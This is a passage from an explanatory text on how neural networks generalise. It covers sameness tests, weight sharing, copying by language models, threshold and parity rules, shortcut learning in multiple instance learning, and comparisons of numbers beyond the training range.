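Whether an ordinary network can discover sameness by itself is easy to test. Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, gave networks two strings of binary digits and trained them to say whether the strings were equal. A single unit cannot do this even for strings of one digit, since the equal pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same average as the unequal pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Two ReLU units can, because

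max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x) = |x − y|

which is 0 only when x and y are equal. A small hidden layer is therefore enough to represent the rule for strings of any fixed length.

With one hidden layer, the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs but only 48 to 55 percent on new pairs, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy did not depend on the length of the strings, which ranged from 2 to 100 digits, and widening the networks did not improve it. Using five hidden layers instead of one raised accuracy from 55 to 61 percent on three-digit strings, which offer only eight equal pairs to learn from. On ten-digit strings, accuracy rose to no more than 68 percent even when the training set contained 95 percent of the pairs.

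Kopparti and Weyde then added units that compute |x − y| for each pair of digits. When these units stood beside the hidden layer, accuracy on new pairs was 100 percent, even with a tenth of the data. They tried the same two designs on four other tasks, with these results on the test pairs:

| Task | Plain network | With difference units |
|---|---|---|
| Is the first number at least as large as the second? | 75% | 100% |
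| Do the digits add up to at least 3? | 77% | 100% |
| Is one string the reverse of the other? | 50% | 58% |
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 51% | 62% |

The first two are threshold rules, and a single unit can represent either. For the sum of the digits, the unit needs a weight of 1 on every digit and a bias of −2.5. The plain networks learned something useful about both rules but got about a quarter of their answers wrong.

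Training independence alone does not explain these failures. In the longer strings, every digit takes both values during training, so a new pair normally lies inside the training space. In one test, Kopparti and Weyde also ensured that every string in the test set had appeared in training as part of an unequal pair, and accuracy stayed at 50 to 52 percent. Marcus had noted in 1998 that networks sometimes generalise within their training space and sometimes do not. An input that stays at zero throughout training is therefore enough to cause a failure, but networks can also fail when every input varies.

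### A proof for identity

For one class of cases there is a theorem. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, begin with a puzzle. The words AA, GG, LL and MM are good, and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people will say at once that YY is good and YZ is bad. Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learner gives the word w after training on the data D, and let τ be an operation that changes some words and leaves others alone. The theorem has two conditions:

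1. τ(D) = D, so the operation leaves the training data as they were.
2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so changing the data and the test word together makes no difference to the rating.

It follows that L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), which means that the learner gives w and τ(w) the same rating.

For the puzzle, let τ exchange Y and Z whenever one of them is the second letter. The first condition holds because the training words contain neither letter. The second depends on the learner and how the letters are encoded. Suppose each letter is one-hot encoded, with 26 inputs of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Exchanging Y and Z then swaps the last two of the word's 52 inputs. The weights on those two inputs start as random draws from the same distribution, and the training data does not distinguish them. One training run may rate YY above YZ by chance, but over many runs the two words get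 the same distribution of ratings.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove this for recurrent networks and for deep networks trained by gradient descent or by Adam, a popular variant of it. *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (2023) applies the theorem to networks whose inputs are points joined by links.

The proof's second condition may fail if the codes of different letters overlap, and networks with such codes partly generalised to new letters in computer experiments by Brugiapaglia and colleagues. A single training word with Y as its second letter breaks the first condition. The theorem then no longer applies, but the network may still fail to learn the rule, as Kopparti and Weyde found with strings they reused in unequal pairs. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues re-examined equality in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural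 networks* and took a more favourable view of simple networks without built-in symbols.

### Sharing weights

The trouble comes from weights that learn separately, so one can try making them learn together. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image classifiers, does this by applying the same learned weights at every position of the input, which is called weight sharing. Mitchell and Bowers repeated Marcus's experiment with five-digit numbers, training on the sixteen even ones and testing on the sixteen odd ones. They compared two networks that had no hidden layer and differed only in weight sharing. Over 100 runs, the ordinary network copied 12 percent of the odd numbers correctly, probably helped by lucky starting weights. The convolutional network copied all of them, because what it learned at the first four positions also applied at the fifth.

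They solved the infants' task in a similar way, this time sharing weights between words. Each word has three inputs, one for each place in the sentence. In "wo fe wo" the inputs for "wo" are 1, 0, 1, and those for "fe" are 0, 1, 0. A set of weights that responds to 1, 0, 1 therefore detects the pattern ABA whatever the word is, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest response, passes the result to the output. This network classified every new sentence correctly. The same design without weight sharing scored 45 percent, about chance level.

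Both convolutional networks succeeded because they can compute fewer functions than the ordinary ones, which left fewer wrong rules for them to learn. Mitchell and Bowers accept Marcus's diagnosis of ordinary networks but reject his wider claim that networks need overlapping features to generalise. Marcus had answered a similar proposal in 1998, when critics suggested a tiny network that moves along the string and copies one digit at a time. He agreed that it would work but called it an implementation of the program "copy each bit until the string is empty". Mitchell and Bowers partly concede this, since they describe shared weights and algebraic variables as two ways of meeting the same requirement. The smaller disagreement that remains is over who supplies the requirement. In both experiments, the designers studied the task before choosing which weights to share, across positions in one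 case and across words in the other.

An ordinary network may also have learned more than its first answers suggest. Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022), in *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks to name the shape, size and colour of small figures in an image of eight by eight pixels. The figures always appeared in the same half of the image. The networks were perfect in that half and at chance in the other, as input independence would predict. When training continued on the whole image, some of them named the shapes perfectly within 100,000 trials, while networks without the earlier training needed at least 600,000. The networks had kept something they learned about the shapes, and mainly lacked a connection to it from the untrained half.

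In their second experiment, Huang and colleagues left one of the nine shapes out of training. The networks always named the size and colour of objects with that shape correctly but never named the shape, which is worse than guessing. The cause was again output independence, since the unit for the missing shape had learned to output 0 every time.

### Copying in the models of 2026

Today's language models are transformers, which use the same weights at every position of a text and can draw directly on anything earlier in it. A 1 in the last place is therefore much less unfamiliar to a transformer than to Marcus's network, although a transformer could still learn that the last digit is always 0 if every training example ended that way. Recent copying tests differ from Marcus's. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that small transformers learned to copy sequences of sixteen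 symbols, and describes the task as trivial. Any symbol could occur at any position in training, so the test cases contained no new feature.

Language models have more trouble with longer strings. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat strings of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. All three models made mistakes on a substantial share of the strings, and they often copied well under half of the longer ones exactly. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, further on this task did not fix the problem.

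Training independence cannot be the reason, since both symbols occur everywhere in the models' training. Wen and colleagues think a model copies by finding an earlier stretch that resembles the last few symbols it has written and continuing as that stretch did, instead of keeping count of its place in the string. This works well for ordinary prose, where stretches rarely recur, but a repetitive string has many matching stretches, and the model can jump to the wrong one. To test this, they repeated a block of four to ten digits up to a length of 1,000 and flipped some digits at random. The fewer digits they flipped, the worse the models copied.

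To remedy this, they changed how the network represents position, arranging the text as a grid with a new row at each line break. The symbol to copy is then always in the row above, a fixed number of columns away. One-layer transformers with this arrangement copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than any they were trained on.

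## Can a network learn a threshold when the test cases resemble the training cases?

Marcus's odd numbers had a feature that never occurred in training. Classification is usually easier, because the new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Marcus expects neural networks to do well under those conditions, and for a threshold rule one can calculate how well.

### One number and one cut-off

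Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and n training examples are evenly spaced across that range. The largest number labeled no and the smallest labeled yes are then 1/n apart. The examples don't show where in this gap the answer changes, so the best place for the learned cut-off is the middle. The true cut-off is at most 1/(2n) away, and only new numbers between the two get a wrong answer. With 1,000 examples, that is at most 0.05 percent of new cases. If the examples fall at random instead, the gaps vary in size and the error averages about 1/(2n).

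Training brings a single sigmoid unit close to this result, but slowly. The unit's output is 0.9 where w(x − c) equals 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, and 0.1 where it equals −2.2. The band of inputs with outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 is therefore 4.4/w wide. With a weight of 10, the band covers almost half the range from 0 to 1, and with a weight of 1,000 it covers less than half a percent.

A wide band does not cause errors by itself, because the answer depends only on where the output crosses 0.5. But while the curve is shallow, examples far from the cut-off still add to the loss, and a surplus of them on one side shifts the learned cut-off. If the true cut-off is 0.2, examples are plentiful and the weight stays at 10, the squared error is lowest with a learned cut-off of 0.197. The unit then gets 0.3 percent of new numbers wrong, however many examples it has. As the weight grows, distant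 examples stop mattering and the learned cut-off settles between the two nearest examples. The remaining errors all lie in a thin strip beside the true cut-off, where a person with the same examples would also have to guess.

An interval rule has two cut-offs, so the total error is at most 1/n. It can also fail in ways that a single cut-off cannot. If the interval is narrower than the distance between examples, it may contain none of them. The network then learns to answer no every time, which is right in almost every case even though the network has not learned the rule. With exactly two hidden units, training can also move both units to the same edge of the interval, so designers usually include more units than the rule requires. The schmister's age range is wide enough that a few dozen examples spread over a lifetime would include several inside it.

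All these figures assume that new numbers also lie between 0 and 1, since numbers beyond the training range behave differently.

### A signal with a hundred samples

Some tasks, such as the cold-store alarm, take a signal of, say, 100 samples and require a yes if any sample exceeds 1. The averaging argument that ruled out a single unit for two samples also rules one out here. The hundred signals that have one spike of 1.2, each at a different position, and zeros elsewhere average to a flat signal of 0.012. A unit that answers yes to all of them also answers yes to this flat signal, which should get a no. If the unit correctly answers no when every sample is 0, a flat signal of 0.5 gets an even higher sum, because a hundred samples of 0.5 add up to far more than one sample of 1.2.

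In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives all the samples. With one steep unit per sample, as before, the network needs 100 hidden units and 10,201 weights and biases. It can fail if all the spikes in its training examples occur at positions 1 to 50 and a new signal has a spike at position 80. If positions 51 to 100 were silent throughout training, the weights from those positions never changed, because of what Marcus called training independence. The new spike therefore changes the output only by a small random amount, and the network outputs "no", as it does for silence.

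Adding flat signals of 0.5 to the training set makes the problem slightly worse. Positions 51 to 100 are then active in training, but only in signals whose answer is no, so gradient descent lowers the output's sensitivity to them. A spike at position 80 now makes the network more confident in answering no, even though its height of 1.2 is well inside the training range. The network therefore misses spikes at half the positions.

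### One detector for every position

The repair is to use the same small unit at every position and keep only its largest output:

hₜ = σ(wxₜ + b)

answer = max(h₁, h₂, …, h₁₀₀)

With w = 20 and b = −20, the detector outputs 0.98 for a sample of 1.2 and 0.00005 for a sample of 0.5. A signal with one spike therefore gets 0.98, and a flat signal gets 0.00005 whatever its length. The network has two adjustable numbers instead of 10,201. The detector is a convolution that covers one sample at a time, and the second step is max pooling.

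Average pooling would not work. The signal with one spike of 1.2 would score about 0.01, while a flat signal of 0.9, which should be classified as "no", would score 0.12.

As long as w is positive, the detector's largest output comes from the largest sample. The network then computes σ(w × max(x) + b), so the signal task becomes the task with one number and one cut-off. The error is again inversely proportional to the number of examples. All positions use the same weight, so a network trained on spikes at positions 1 to 50 can also handle a spike at position 80. Mitchell and Bowers used the same property to get their convolutional network to copy odd numbers.

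A designer can also leave the network fully connected and change the training data. *Learning in the Machine* (2019) reports that a fully connected network trained on ordinary handwritten digits lost more than 60 percentage points of accuracy on shifted digits. When the training set included shifted digits, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. On small colour photographs, the gap fell from about 20 percent to within 2 percent. Varied data can therefore replace built-in weight sharing, but the network needs more data.

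Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated how many more examples a network needs when it doesn't share weights across positions. In their model, two student networks learn to reproduce the answers of a fixed convolutional network, the teacher. One student uses the same weights at all P positions, and the other has separate weights for each. When the positions vary independently, both students go through the same stages of learning, but the one with separate weights takes exactly P times as many steps. Each step uses a new example, so a signal with 100 positions would require 100 times as many examples. The figure may not carry over exactly to the alarm, because their networks have many features at each position and add up the positions' outputs instead of taking the largest. Lahoti and colleagues, whose 2024 work Mori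 and Weber cite, studied a task closer to the alarm, in which the signal was hidden in one of several patches of the input. A network with separate weights again needed more examples, by a factor of roughly the number of patches.

The advantage of sharing weights depends on how much the positions differ. In a temperature record, neighbouring samples are nearly equal, so a network with separate weights learns about several positions from each example. Mori and Weber found that correlation between positions reduced the benefit of sharing. When the answers were noisy and both networks used the same learning rate, the one with separate weights ended with the lower error. When they tuned each learning rate to the length of training, the network with separate weights did better in short runs and the convolutional one did better in long runs.

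Weight sharing is also only part of what convolution contributes. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) describes a class of problems that convolutional networks learn efficiently by gradient descent and that are hard for fully connected networks of manageable size. The paper argues that locality, the restriction of each unit to a few neighbouring inputs, also matters. Mori and Weber quantified the effect of locality too. A student whose detector was as wide as the teacher's needed a number of examples proportional to D, the number of features at each position, while one with a wider detector needed a number proportional to D log D.

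### A test with bait

A network with max pooling can still learn the wrong rule. If the detector's weight starts out negative, its largest output comes from the smallest sample. Suppose the training set contains only spike signals, labeled yes, and flat signals of 0.5, labeled no. The smallest sample is 0 in every spike signal and 0.5 in every flat one, so gradient descent makes the weight more negative, and the network learns to answer yes if any sample is below about 0.25. It gets every training example right but wrongly answers yes to a silent signal. If the training set also contains silent signals, this shortcut no longer fits, and the poor training score at least reveals the problem. Restarting training with a positive weight solves it.

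The hundred-sample task is an illustration worked out on paper. The nearest published experiment is in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023). In multiple instance learning, each input is a bag of items, and the answer is yes if at least one item is positive, just as one malignant cell is enough for a diagnosis of cancer. Each item in the experiment was a list of 16 numbers. Ordinary items had values scattered around 0. Half of the positive items had a wider scatter, so a value of 3 or more in any place was a strong sign that the item was positive. The other half had values centred on 1.

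Raff and Holt then added bait, a very easily detected item with values close to −10, to every negative bag in training. In the test, the bait appeared only in positive bags. A network that had learned to look for positive items would not be affected, but one that had learned to answer yes whenever the bait was missing would get every bag wrong.

Each network trained on 100,000 bags and was tested on 10,000. An older and little-used design called mi-Net, which scores every item with the same weights and takes the highest score, reached 99.1 percent in training and 99.3 percent in the test. Four popular newer designs reached 100 percent in training and 0 in the test. One of them, MI-Net, has a final fully connected layer that receives information from all the items together, so the absence of an item can lead the network to label a bag positive.

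Raff and Holt set this trap deliberately by making the test bags unlike the training bags. Both rules fitted the training examples perfectly. If the negative test bags had still contained the bait, the same networks would presumably have scored close to 100 percent, and nobody would have noticed which rule they had learned. High accuracy on similar cases shows that a network has found a rule that works on those cases, which may not be the rule its designer intended.

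The restriction that protected mi-Net also limits the rules it can learn. In another of Raff and Holt's tests, a bag was positive only if it contained items of two different kinds. A network that takes the largest of its separate item scores cannot represent this rule, because if neither kind is enough on its own, the largest score stays low when both are present. mi-Net scored 73.5 percent in training and 50 percent in the test. The design suits tasks such as an alarm that any single sample can trigger, and its designer has to know in advance that the task is of that kind.

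### Measured signals

Real signals rarely depend on a single cut-off, and researchers compare networks on harder tasks. Greydanus and Kobak (2024) introduced a small artificial data set for this purpose in *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D*. They drew a 12-point curve as a template for each of the ten digits. For each example, a program pads a template with zeros, shifts it by a random distance, adds noise, smooths the result and reduces it to 40 points. The standard training set has 4,000 examples, and the same program generates the test cases.

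Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, classified 32 percent of the test cases correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A fully connected network with hidden layers reached 68 percent, a recurrent network 91 and a convolutional network 94. An experienced human scored about 96. The ranking fits the alarm example, since the digit's position varies at random and the convolutional network does not have to learn each position separately. The human did better only with a small training set, and the convolutional network overtook the human when it had more than 4,000 examples. Greydanus and Kobak also found that pooling helped most when examples were scarce and made little difference when they were plentiful.

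Later designs closed the gap without extra data. Beebe, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset*, trained networks with more elaborate convolutions. One was a dilated network, whose detectors skip samples at regular intervals to cover a longer stretch of the signal. The two best designs were close to or above the human score after 1,000 training steps, and above it after 10,000. The human score comes from one person, so it is a rough benchmark, but networks clearly have no general difficulty with signals like these when the test and training cases come from the same source.

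Some signal problems turn out to be threshold tasks. In *Never a Dull Moment*, Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023) reduced every signal in a standard archive of 128 time-series problems to its mean and standard deviation, which removed all information about the order of the samples. A linear classifier, which applies a cut-off to a weighted sum, beat chance on 69 of the 128 problems using only these two numbers.

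It was 100 percent accurate on two of them. The first used the voltage in a circuit connecting an insect to its food. Each class had its own typical mean voltage, so cut-offs on the mean were enough. The second task was to tell whether a hand movement came from a younger or an older actor. The younger actor's hand position had a lower mean and varied less, probably because that actor was shorter. Henderson and colleagues warn that a small change in the camera's angle or distance would break this rule.

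Beating chance is a low standard, and adding 22 measures of how the signals change over time raised accuracy by 33.7 percentage points on average. But the extra measures brought no significant improvement on 45 of the 124 problems where the comparison was possible. A network that scores well on such a problem may have learned a cut-off on the signal's average and nothing about its shape. It would have succeeded at learning a threshold, though its designers might think it had learned more.

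### Rules that give no partial credit

Some rules that are as short to state as a threshold rule are far harder to learn by gradient descent, even when the test and training cases come from the same source. The best-known example is parity, where the answer is whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions in a string of binary digits is odd or even. If the secret positions are the first and third, then 101 is even and 100 is odd. Kopparti and Weyde's odd-or-even task is the special case in which every position counts.

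Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Deep Learning*, trained networks on random parities of this kind. They used a hidden layer of 10d units for strings of d digits, which is enough to represent any parity. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, and at about 30 digits the networks did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

Parity differs from a threshold rule in how accurate a nearly correct rule is. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rules "above 0.5" and "above 0.6" agree on 90 percent of cases. A unit whose cut is slightly off is therefore right most of the time, and its loss falls steadily as the cut moves towards the right place. Two different parities, however, agree on exactly half of all strings. If a position counts in one parity but not the other, changing the digit there changes only one of the two answers. So of every two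 strings that differ only at that position, the parities agree on one and disagree on the other. A network that has found 14 of 15 secret positions and computes their parity is therefore no more accurate than one that guesses.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let H be a set of possible target rules, each unrelated to the others in the way that parities are. Let V measure how much the slopes of the loss, at some fixed setting w of the weights, vary from one target rule to another. Then

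V ≤ G(w)² / |H|

where |H| is the number of rules in the set and G(w) limits how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. For strings of 30 digits there are 2³⁰ parities, more than a billion, so the slopes are almost identical whichever rule is the right one. Gradient descent then receives practically no information about where to go. The theorem holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not escape it.

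Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also combined parity with a threshold rule. Each image showed a straight line, and the question was whether its angle was less than 90 degrees. The network received several images at once and had to say whether the number of yes answers was odd or even. It learned much faster when training also supplied the answer for each line than when training supplied only the final odd or even. The gap grew with the number of images, and without the answers for each line, training sometimes made no progress at all. The networks could learn the angle threshold, but had difficulty when they were trained only on the parity of the answers.

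Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent fails on random parities under certain conditions, such as a little random noise in each step or limited memory for each example. They also trained a network to classify images of 13 by 13 squares, each randomly black or white, by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network, which had three hidden layers of 128 units, learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

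The examples contain enough information to find the rule. Each one gives an equation about which positions count, and Abbe and Sandon note that slightly more than n examples are enough to solve the equations for a string of n digits. A standard method for solving sets of equations finds a parity over 30 digits almost at once. They also argue that a network can learn parity if its starting weights are chosen carefully enough instead of at random. The difficulty comes from the usual way of training, and it affects a family of rules unlike most of what people want classifiers to learn. In photographs, for example, a blue patch at the top left is weak evidence of an outdoor scene, and a network can start from that evidence and improve on it.

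The 2017 and 2018 results still stand, and later work has extended them. According to Mori and Weber, Kiani and colleagues proved in 2024 that some classes of convolutional and other symmetric networks are also extremely hard to learn by methods of this type. Building the right symmetry into a network reduces how many examples it needs but does not make every rule learnable.

### A perfect training score from a useless network

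Abbe and Sandon's network fitted all its training images but learned nothing that helped with new ones. In *How Can Deep Neural Networks Fail Even With Global Optima?*, Guan (2024) showed by construction that a network can do the same with a simple threshold rule. A global optimum, as in the title, is a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss, which is zero for these examples.

The simplest case is a cut-off at 0.5 for numbers between 0 and 1. Guan places a triangular peak made from ReLU units around each training example. With examples at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each peak is 1 at its example and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.1. A second layer keeps only the top tenth of each peak, rescales it to a height of 1, and makes it negative for examples below 0.5. The network gives exactly the right output for all six examples. For 0.605 it gives a weak yes, but for 0.62 it outputs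 0, which is neither yes nor no. The network resembles the five-bump network built by Nielsen's recipe, except that it also fails between its training examples.

For a single number, this construction needs more units than there are examples, which Guan notes is rare in practice. For images of three by three pixels, with grey values from 0 to 255, it needs far fewer units than examples. An image is dark if every pixel is below 128 and light if every pixel is 128 or above. The training set contains every dark or light image made of even grey values, about 36 quadrillion in all. A network with 2,313 units in its first hidden layer and 2 in its second classifies all of them correctly. Yet it gives no answer for any image with an odd grey value, even one that differs from a training image by a single step in one pixel. It classifies only one in 512 of all dark and light images correctly, and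 adding layers does not help.

Guan sets all these weights by hand, so the proofs do not show that gradient descent would ever reach them. For the dark-and-light task, it probably would not. A single sigmoid unit with nine inputs, one per pixel, shows why. Its weights and bias all start at 0. Grey values are divided by 255, so a typical dark image has pixels around 0.25 and a typical light one around 0.75. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on one image of each kind together raises every weight by 0.0125 and leaves the bias unchanged. Other typical pairs have much the same effect. After many steps, all nine weights are positive, the bias is negative to balance them, and the unit adds up the pixels and compares the total with a cut-off. This works as well for odd grey values as for even ones.

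To reach Guan's solution, training would instead have to build a separate peak for each of the 128 grey values at each pixel, from units with weights of 255, −510 and 255 that cancel exactly. Changing the weights in that direction helps with only some of the images, while raising all nine weights helps with every image, so the loss falls much more steeply when all nine rise. Once the sum of the pixels separates dark images from light ones, the loss is close to zero and the weights change little after that. In a larger network, too, the slopes at the start of training add up the effects of all the examples. This argument is based on the early steps of training and is not a proof for every network, but it does explain why parity is different. No simple change to the weights helps with most parity examples at once, so a network has to fit them more or less one by one.

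## What happens when the numbers leave the training range?

The rule "is the first number greater than the second?" suits experiments on numbers beyond the training range, because the test numbers can be arbitrarily large without changing the task.

### Comparing larger and larger numbers

Faber and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Neural Status Registers*, trained an ordinary network on this rule. It had one input for each number, a hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units and one output unit. Each number entered as a single value, so no input stayed at 0 throughout training, as one did in Marcus's example with odd numbers. The network trained for 50,000 passes over all 400 pairs of integers from −10 to 9. For each test, Faber and Wattenhofer picked a random number n of a given size and had the network compare it with the 11 integers from n − 5 to n + 5. They averaged the accuracy over 100 runs.

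The networks got every training pair right, and every test pair with numbers on the order of 100. Accuracy was 96 percent at 1,000, 71 percent at 10,000 and 49 percent at 100,000. It then stayed at 48 percent up to 10 trillion, the largest size in the experiment. The right answer is yes for 5 of the 11 pairs and no for 6, so a network that always gives the same answer is right 45 or 55 percent of the time, and at 100,000 the networks did no better than that.

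The networks never learned equality. Only 20 of the 400 training pairs are equal, so the networks reached 95 percent in training by always answering no, and they scored 50 percent on balanced tests. This was partly because the training set was unbalanced. A later version of the paper, *Neural Status Registers* (Faber and Wattenhofer, 2023), used equal numbers of yes and no examples and reported the average error of the outputs, where guessing gives about 0.5. The ordinary network's error on equality was then 0.18 for numbers around 10, 0.28 around 100 and 0.47 around 1,000. It had learned something about equality, but it began to fail at smaller numbers than it did on "greater than".

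As with the other threshold tasks, suitable weights exist, and the 2020 paper lists some. One hidden unit that computes 100x₁ − 100x₂ − 50 is enough for "greater than", and two such units are enough for equality.

### Weights that almost cancel

Those hand-set weights work for integers of any size because 100 and −100 cancel, leaving only the difference between the numbers. Training tends to find weights that almost cancel. Suppose a unit ends up with the score

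x₁ − 0.999x₂ − 0.5

and answers yes when the score is above zero. On the training pairs, having 0.999 instead of 1 changes the score by at most 0.01. With exact weights every score would be at least 0.5 away from zero, so the unit gets all 400 pairs right.

For a test pair, let x₁ be n and x₂ be n + k, where k runs from −5 to 5. The score becomes

0.001n − 0.999k − 0.5

The first term multiplies the mismatch between the weights by the size of the numbers. It keeps growing with n, while the other two terms stay the same. The last column of the table below gives the average accuracy that Faber and Wattenhofer measured for their networks.

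| Size of n | Score when the numbers are equal | Correct answers out of 11 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.4 | 11 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 99.5 | 5 | 0.49 |

Just above 500, the unit starts to classify a number as greater than itself. From about 5,500, it outputs yes for all 11 pairs. The measured decline is more gradual, probably because each run ended with a different mismatch. In the 2023 version, the error on "greater than" varied little between runs at 1,000 but a great deal at 10,000, as expected if only some networks had failed at that size. The unit would get all 11 pairs right at a million only if the mismatch were smaller than 0.0000005.

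Gradient descent is unlikely to remove such a small mismatch, because removing it would hardly reduce the loss. If the weights and bias are all ten times larger, the unit outputs 0.0067 for a pair of zeros, and the mismatch changes the output for equal numbers by less than 0.0007 across the training range.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that continued training eventually helps. When a straight line can separate the two classes, gradient descent on a single-layer classifier moves towards the line that is farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. For pairs of integers this is the line x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, whose two weights are equal and opposite. Training therefore approaches the right rule, but the error in the line's direction shrinks only logarithmically as the loss falls. Roughly, a loss of one in a thousand has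 to fall to one in a million to halve that error. The theorem covers networks with hidden layers only in a restricted setting, so it is an approximate guide to Faber and Wattenhofer's networks.

Hidden layers add a further difficulty because sigmoid units saturate, meaning their output is almost exactly 1 for any large positive sum and almost exactly 0 for any large negative one. For example, a hidden unit with weights 1 and −0.9 and no bias has a sum of 10.9 for the pair (100, 99) and 9.1 for (100, 101), which gives outputs of 0.99998 and 0.99989. A large weight in the next layer could still amplify this small difference. For (1,000, 999) and (1,000, 1,001), the sums are 100.9 and 99.1, and both outputs equal 1 to forty decimal places, so the unit's output can no longer be used to tell which number is larger. Once all 20 hidden units have saturated like this, the output unit receives the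 same values for all 11 test pairs and gives them all the same answer.

### Subtracting first

Faber and Wattenhofer's remedy, the Neural Status Register, is a small network that copies a part of ordinary computer processors. To compare two numbers, a processor subtracts one from the other and sets two bits, one for the sign of the result and one for whether it is zero. All six comparisons, from "greater than" to "not equal", follow from these two bits. The network does the same with smooth curves, so that gradient descent can train it.

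It begins by forming two weighted averages of its inputs, m and s. The weights in each average are positive and add up to 1, so with two inputs

m = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

s = c·x₁ + (1 − c)·x₂

m − s = (a − c)(x₁ − x₂)

Whatever values a and c take, the weights on x₁ and x₂ in the last line cancel exactly. A near miss like 0.999 is impossible, and a badly chosen a or c only rescales the difference or reverses its sign. Writing d for m − s, the register then computes

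sign bit: S = tanh(λd)

zero bit: Z = 1 − 2·tanh²(λd)

answer: σ(b + w₁S + w₂Z)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, the designer sets the scale λ, and training adjusts b, w₁ and w₂. With λ = 1, w₁ = 100, w₂ = 0 and b = −50, the register computes "greater than". A difference of 1 gives a sign bit of 0.76 and a score of 26, and a difference of 0 gives a score of −50. With w₁ = 0, w₂ = 100 and the same bias, it computes equality. These curves also saturate, but only when the two numbers are far apart, and then only the sign of their difference matters.

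A processor's bits are 0 when off, whereas the register's bits are close to −1, or at least negative. The negative values avoid the problem that kept the network from learning the weight on Marcus's last input. If Z were 0 for unequal numbers, training on most pairs would not change w₂.

With the same training pairs and the same number of adjustable values as the ordinary network, the register scored 1.0 on "greater than" at every size up to 10 trillion. On equality it scored 0.99 in training and 0.93 at every larger size. Because the score doesn't change with size, each run seems to have either learned equality for good or failed to learn it. If the failed runs scored at chance, about 14 in 100 runs failed. Faber and Wattenhofer blamed unlucky starting weights, which they had already tried to offset by building ten copies of the register into each network. With the balanced training set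 of 2023, the error on equality was 0.00 throughout.

The designer has to set how sensitive the register is to small differences. With λ = 1, two numbers that differ by 0.5 have a zero bit of 0.57 and look nearly equal. Data with smaller gaps need a larger λ, and Faber and Wattenhofer recommend the inverse of the smallest expected difference. The register is also much less useful when the numbers stay within the training range. In one experiment, a network classified whether the first of two handwritten digits was larger. It was 96.9 percent accurate with a register as its final stage and 95.2 percent accurate with an ordinary network in that place.

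### Units for arithmetic

Faber and Wattenhofer were adding to a family of networks with arithmetic built in. It began when Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, found that ordinary networks trained to reproduce numbers from −5 to 5 went wrong outside that range. Their neural accumulator is a plain weighted sum without a bias or an activation function, and each of its weights has the form

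w = tanh(u) × σ(v)

where training adjusts u and v. This keeps w between −1 and 1 and draws it towards −1, 0 or 1, so that the unit adds an input, ignores it or subtracts it. On subtraction outside the training range, the best ordinary network had an error of 29 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is an untrained network. The accumulator's error was 0. A weighted sum with no restriction on its weights also scored 0, which suggests that the activation functions did most of the damage. Trask and colleagues also built the neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, which can multiply and divide as well.

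In Faber and Wattenhofer's 2023 test, the NALU did worse than the ordinary network at comparisons. Its error on "greater than" was 0.11 at 1,000 and 0.50 at 10,000, while the ordinary network's was 0.01 and 0.23. This is probably because, under the NALU's formula, a weight w reaches exactly 1 or −1 only if u and v grow without limit. Training stops long before that, which leaves weights like 0.999.

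A later design, the neural addition unit, deals with exactly this. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, explain that it confines each weight to the range from −1 to 1 and adds a penalty to the loss, the average over all weights of

min(|w|, 1 − |w|)

The penalty on a weight of −0.999 is tiny, but its slope is as steep there as at −0.6. The penalty therefore keeps pushing the weight until it reaches −1, long after the slope of the ordinary loss has flattened out. Faber and Wattenhofer found that this unit's error on "greater than" was 0.00 at every size they tried, up to 10 million. Its error on equality stayed at about a third. It could not learn equality because it only adds and subtracts, and a weighted sum cannot separate equal pairs from unequal ones.

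These units are specialised, and evidence about them is patchy. Mistry and colleagues noted that researchers had run the field's standard experiment in such different ways that the results weren't directly comparable, and built a common benchmark to replace it.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Most networks have no arithmetic built in, so what they do outside the training range depends on their activation functions. For ReLU units and a single input, the network's output is

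f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ·max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

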